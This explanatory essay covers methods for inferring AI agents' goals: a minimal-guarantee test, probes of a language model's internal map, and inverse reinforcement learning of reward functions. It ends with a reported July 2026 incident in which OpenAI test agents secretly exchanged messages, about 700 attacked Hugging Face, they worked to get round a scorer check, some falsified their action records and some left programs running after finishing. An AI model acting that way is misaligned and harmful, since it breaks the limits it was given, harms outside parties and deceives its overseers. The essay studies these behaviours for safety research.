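People often act for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives money to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax. Each benefit is worth 1 to her and the donation costs her 1.5. If she were guaranteed one benefit whether or not she donated, the other two would be worth 2, so she would still donate. If she were guaranteed two, the third would be worth only 1, and she would keep her money. An observer who guaranteed one benefit at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.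 Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good. The charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives but doesn't value, is never part of such a set.

Ward and colleagues' definition depends on the agent's beliefs, which an observer may not know. They also give a version that refers only to behaviour, and apply it to reinforcement learning agents and language models. The two versions agree if the agent would respond optimally to every relevant change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

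In CoinRun, a tester could give the agent the coin's 10 points at the start of each level. If the agent would then benefit from stopping but still ran to the end, the points would not be its reason for running. Without a benefit from stopping, even an agent that had only wanted the points might keep running.

The test identifies the reason for an action, which may not be the agent's final goal. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that resists being switched off while it fetches coffee. By their definition, the robot intends to stay on, because it would stop resisting if it were certain to stay on anyway. But it may care about staying on only until the coffee arrives. Similarly, if an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will appear under MEG to be at least as directed towards tomorrow as towards next week.

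### Wrong goal or wrong map?

Inferring goals from behaviour works best with capable agents. A language model that fails a task may have a different goal, or it may lack the necessary skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes these cases by measuring what a model can do on subtasks, then how far it uses those abilities in a larger task. For example, a model might be able to take many measurements and average them, but stop after two.

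An agent with the right skills and the right goal can still fail if it is mistaken about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, looked for such mistakes inside a language model. The model had to move through a grid to a goal square, sometimes past objects that looked like goals but weren't.

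The researchers first compared the model's moves with optimal policies on grids of different sizes, with different numbers of obstacles. It did worse on harder grids. Its performance held up when they changed the form of a problem but kept it equally hard, and it also coped with tasks that had several goals. These results make it unlikely that the model was only following a habit such as "move right".

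The researchers then trained probes, which are small programs, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes could recover a rough map of where the model and the goal were, along with some of the moves the model was about to make. When the model reasoned before acting, the information about positions weakened and the information about its next move strengthened.

The model's internal map helped to explain its errors. In many cases where the model seemed to choose badly, its move fitted a mistaken map. For example, if the goal were up and to the right but the map put it up and to the left, the model might step left, and an observer might think it was heading for something else. The internal evidence therefore favoured the explanation that the model had the same goal but a wrong map, rather than a different goal. The moves alone could not have shown which explanation was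 more likely.

However, a probe shows that the information is present in the model, and the model may not use it. A stronger test would alter the internal map and check whether the next move changed to match. The researchers had also told the model which square to reach. The probe might find the same information in a model secretly heading somewhere else, because that model would still need to track its own position and might also keep track of the square it was supposed to reach.

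### Recovering a language model's reward function

Developers often train language models by rewarding certain answers, such as polite or helpful ones. Some researchers have tried to infer those rewards from a model's answers, using inverse reinforcement learning. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) is an early attempt. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) compares the method with how people guess each other's motives.

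A simple case shows what a model's answers can reveal. Suppose a model gives a polite answer to a certain prompt 90 per cent of the time and a rude one 10 per cent of the time. If we treat each answer as a single action by an entropy-regularised agent, the polite answer must be worth more by

λ log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2λ

The observer has to know λ, the weight the agent gives to variety. The observer also can't tell from the answers how much reward one prompt offers compared with another, because adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt wouldn't change the answers.

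A language model also has habits from before this training, because it first learned to imitate a large body of text. Suppose it already gave the polite answer 60 per cent of the time. The training then raised the odds of a polite answer from 1.5 to 9, a factor of six. Such training usually penalises the model for moving away from its old habits. If it did so here, and λ is now the strength of that penalty, the difference in reward is λ log 6, or about 1.8λ. An observer who ignored the old habits would overestimate how strongly the training had rewarded politeness.

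Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, deal with the ambiguity by assigning a probability to each of a range of possible reward functions. They studied a language model that earlier training had made less toxic. The range narrowed as they added evidence over several rounds. Their method also flags prompts on which the inferred reward function can't be trusted, and cases where it may rely on a shortcut, such as penalising swear words but not polite insults.

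They then trained a model with the inferred reward function. Toxicity fell by about as much as with the true reward function, and training followed a similar course. They also report that the method works when the aim is helpfulness instead of low toxicity.

The result suggests that any remaining ambiguity did little harm for this purpose. It doesn't establish that the inferred reward function is correct, since different reward functions can train a model to behave the same way. A narrower range doesn't prove it either, because more evidence can make an observer surer of the wrong answer, as with the passenger who keeps missing flights.

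Bou and colleagues could check the reward function they inferred against a known one, but an auditor who suspects a hidden goal has nothing to check against. Even a perfect reconstruction of the training rewards might miss what the model pursues. In CoinRun, for example, training rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, but the agent learned to move right.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

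In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well thousands of AI agents could break into practice targets. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

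The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, which is much more evidence than the moves of an agent on a grid.

The best evidence that the agents were not trying to steal answers is that they had already found a general way to work out the correct answer to any of their tasks, soon after they began to exchange messages. If correct answers had been all they wanted, they would have had no reason to attack anyone. This resembles Ward and colleagues' test, except that the agents were guaranteed the answers by accident. Many agents were also confident that their own task was impossible to solve by the permitted method, so they had little use for other people's legitimate solutions.

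The messages show that the agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. For about a day and a half before the attack, most activity on the message board was about getting round this check. Agents hoped that records held by Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

But OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and according to METR, the agents could have got a perfect score by handing in the answers they had. An observer who knew this, and assumed that the agents knew it too, would have concluded that they didn't care about their scores. The chains of thought showed that this conclusion, which rests on Bellot and colleagues' assumption that an agent is grounded, would have been wrong.

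Agents that know someone will read their reasoning may write it to mislead. In this case the agents seemed not to expect the scorer to read their reasoning, and showed no interest in disguising it. The investigators found that whenever the agents wrote about falsifying their records, they meant to fool the automatic scorer and never mentioned fooling people. That makes their stated reasons more believable, though these can still be incomplete.

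### Which other motives remained possible?

Some agents seem to have acted to help the others. They ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, or left behind programs that would send the group information about the scorer after the agents themselves had finished. One agent described this as altruistic. Yet many of the agents that took these risks believed the scorer would reject their answers anyway, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed leaving such programs behind removed its own shortly before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its task too great.

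The agents may also have been following instructions. Once they reached the message board, they received requests and assignments from others. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to work together in certain cases, which could explain why they complied. The investigators didn't examine this possibility because it was outside the agreed scope.

Even agents in the same attack could have different goals. One important coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice targets, so that the agents could swap in easier targets. It seemed to lose interest when nobody found a connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have stopped running.

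One of the investigators also wrote about the case on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where a reader suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do it. This is compatible with METR's conclusion, because an agent can want to understand a scorer in order to pass, just as the coffee robot resists being switched off in order to fetch the coffee. METR's evidence identifies an intermediate aim fairly well, but doesn't show whether the agents ultimately wanted a high score, a completed task or the success of the group.

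The evidence has weaknesses. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions, though all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They found that these agents often accepted the point of view of the agent they were studying. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

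The investigators also didn't try to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An obvious experiment would be to tell new agents that nobody will check how they got their answers. Agents that want only a passing score should then hand in the answers and stop, while agents that want to help the group might carry on. But about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI shut down after the incident, so the investigators couldn't run this experiment on it.
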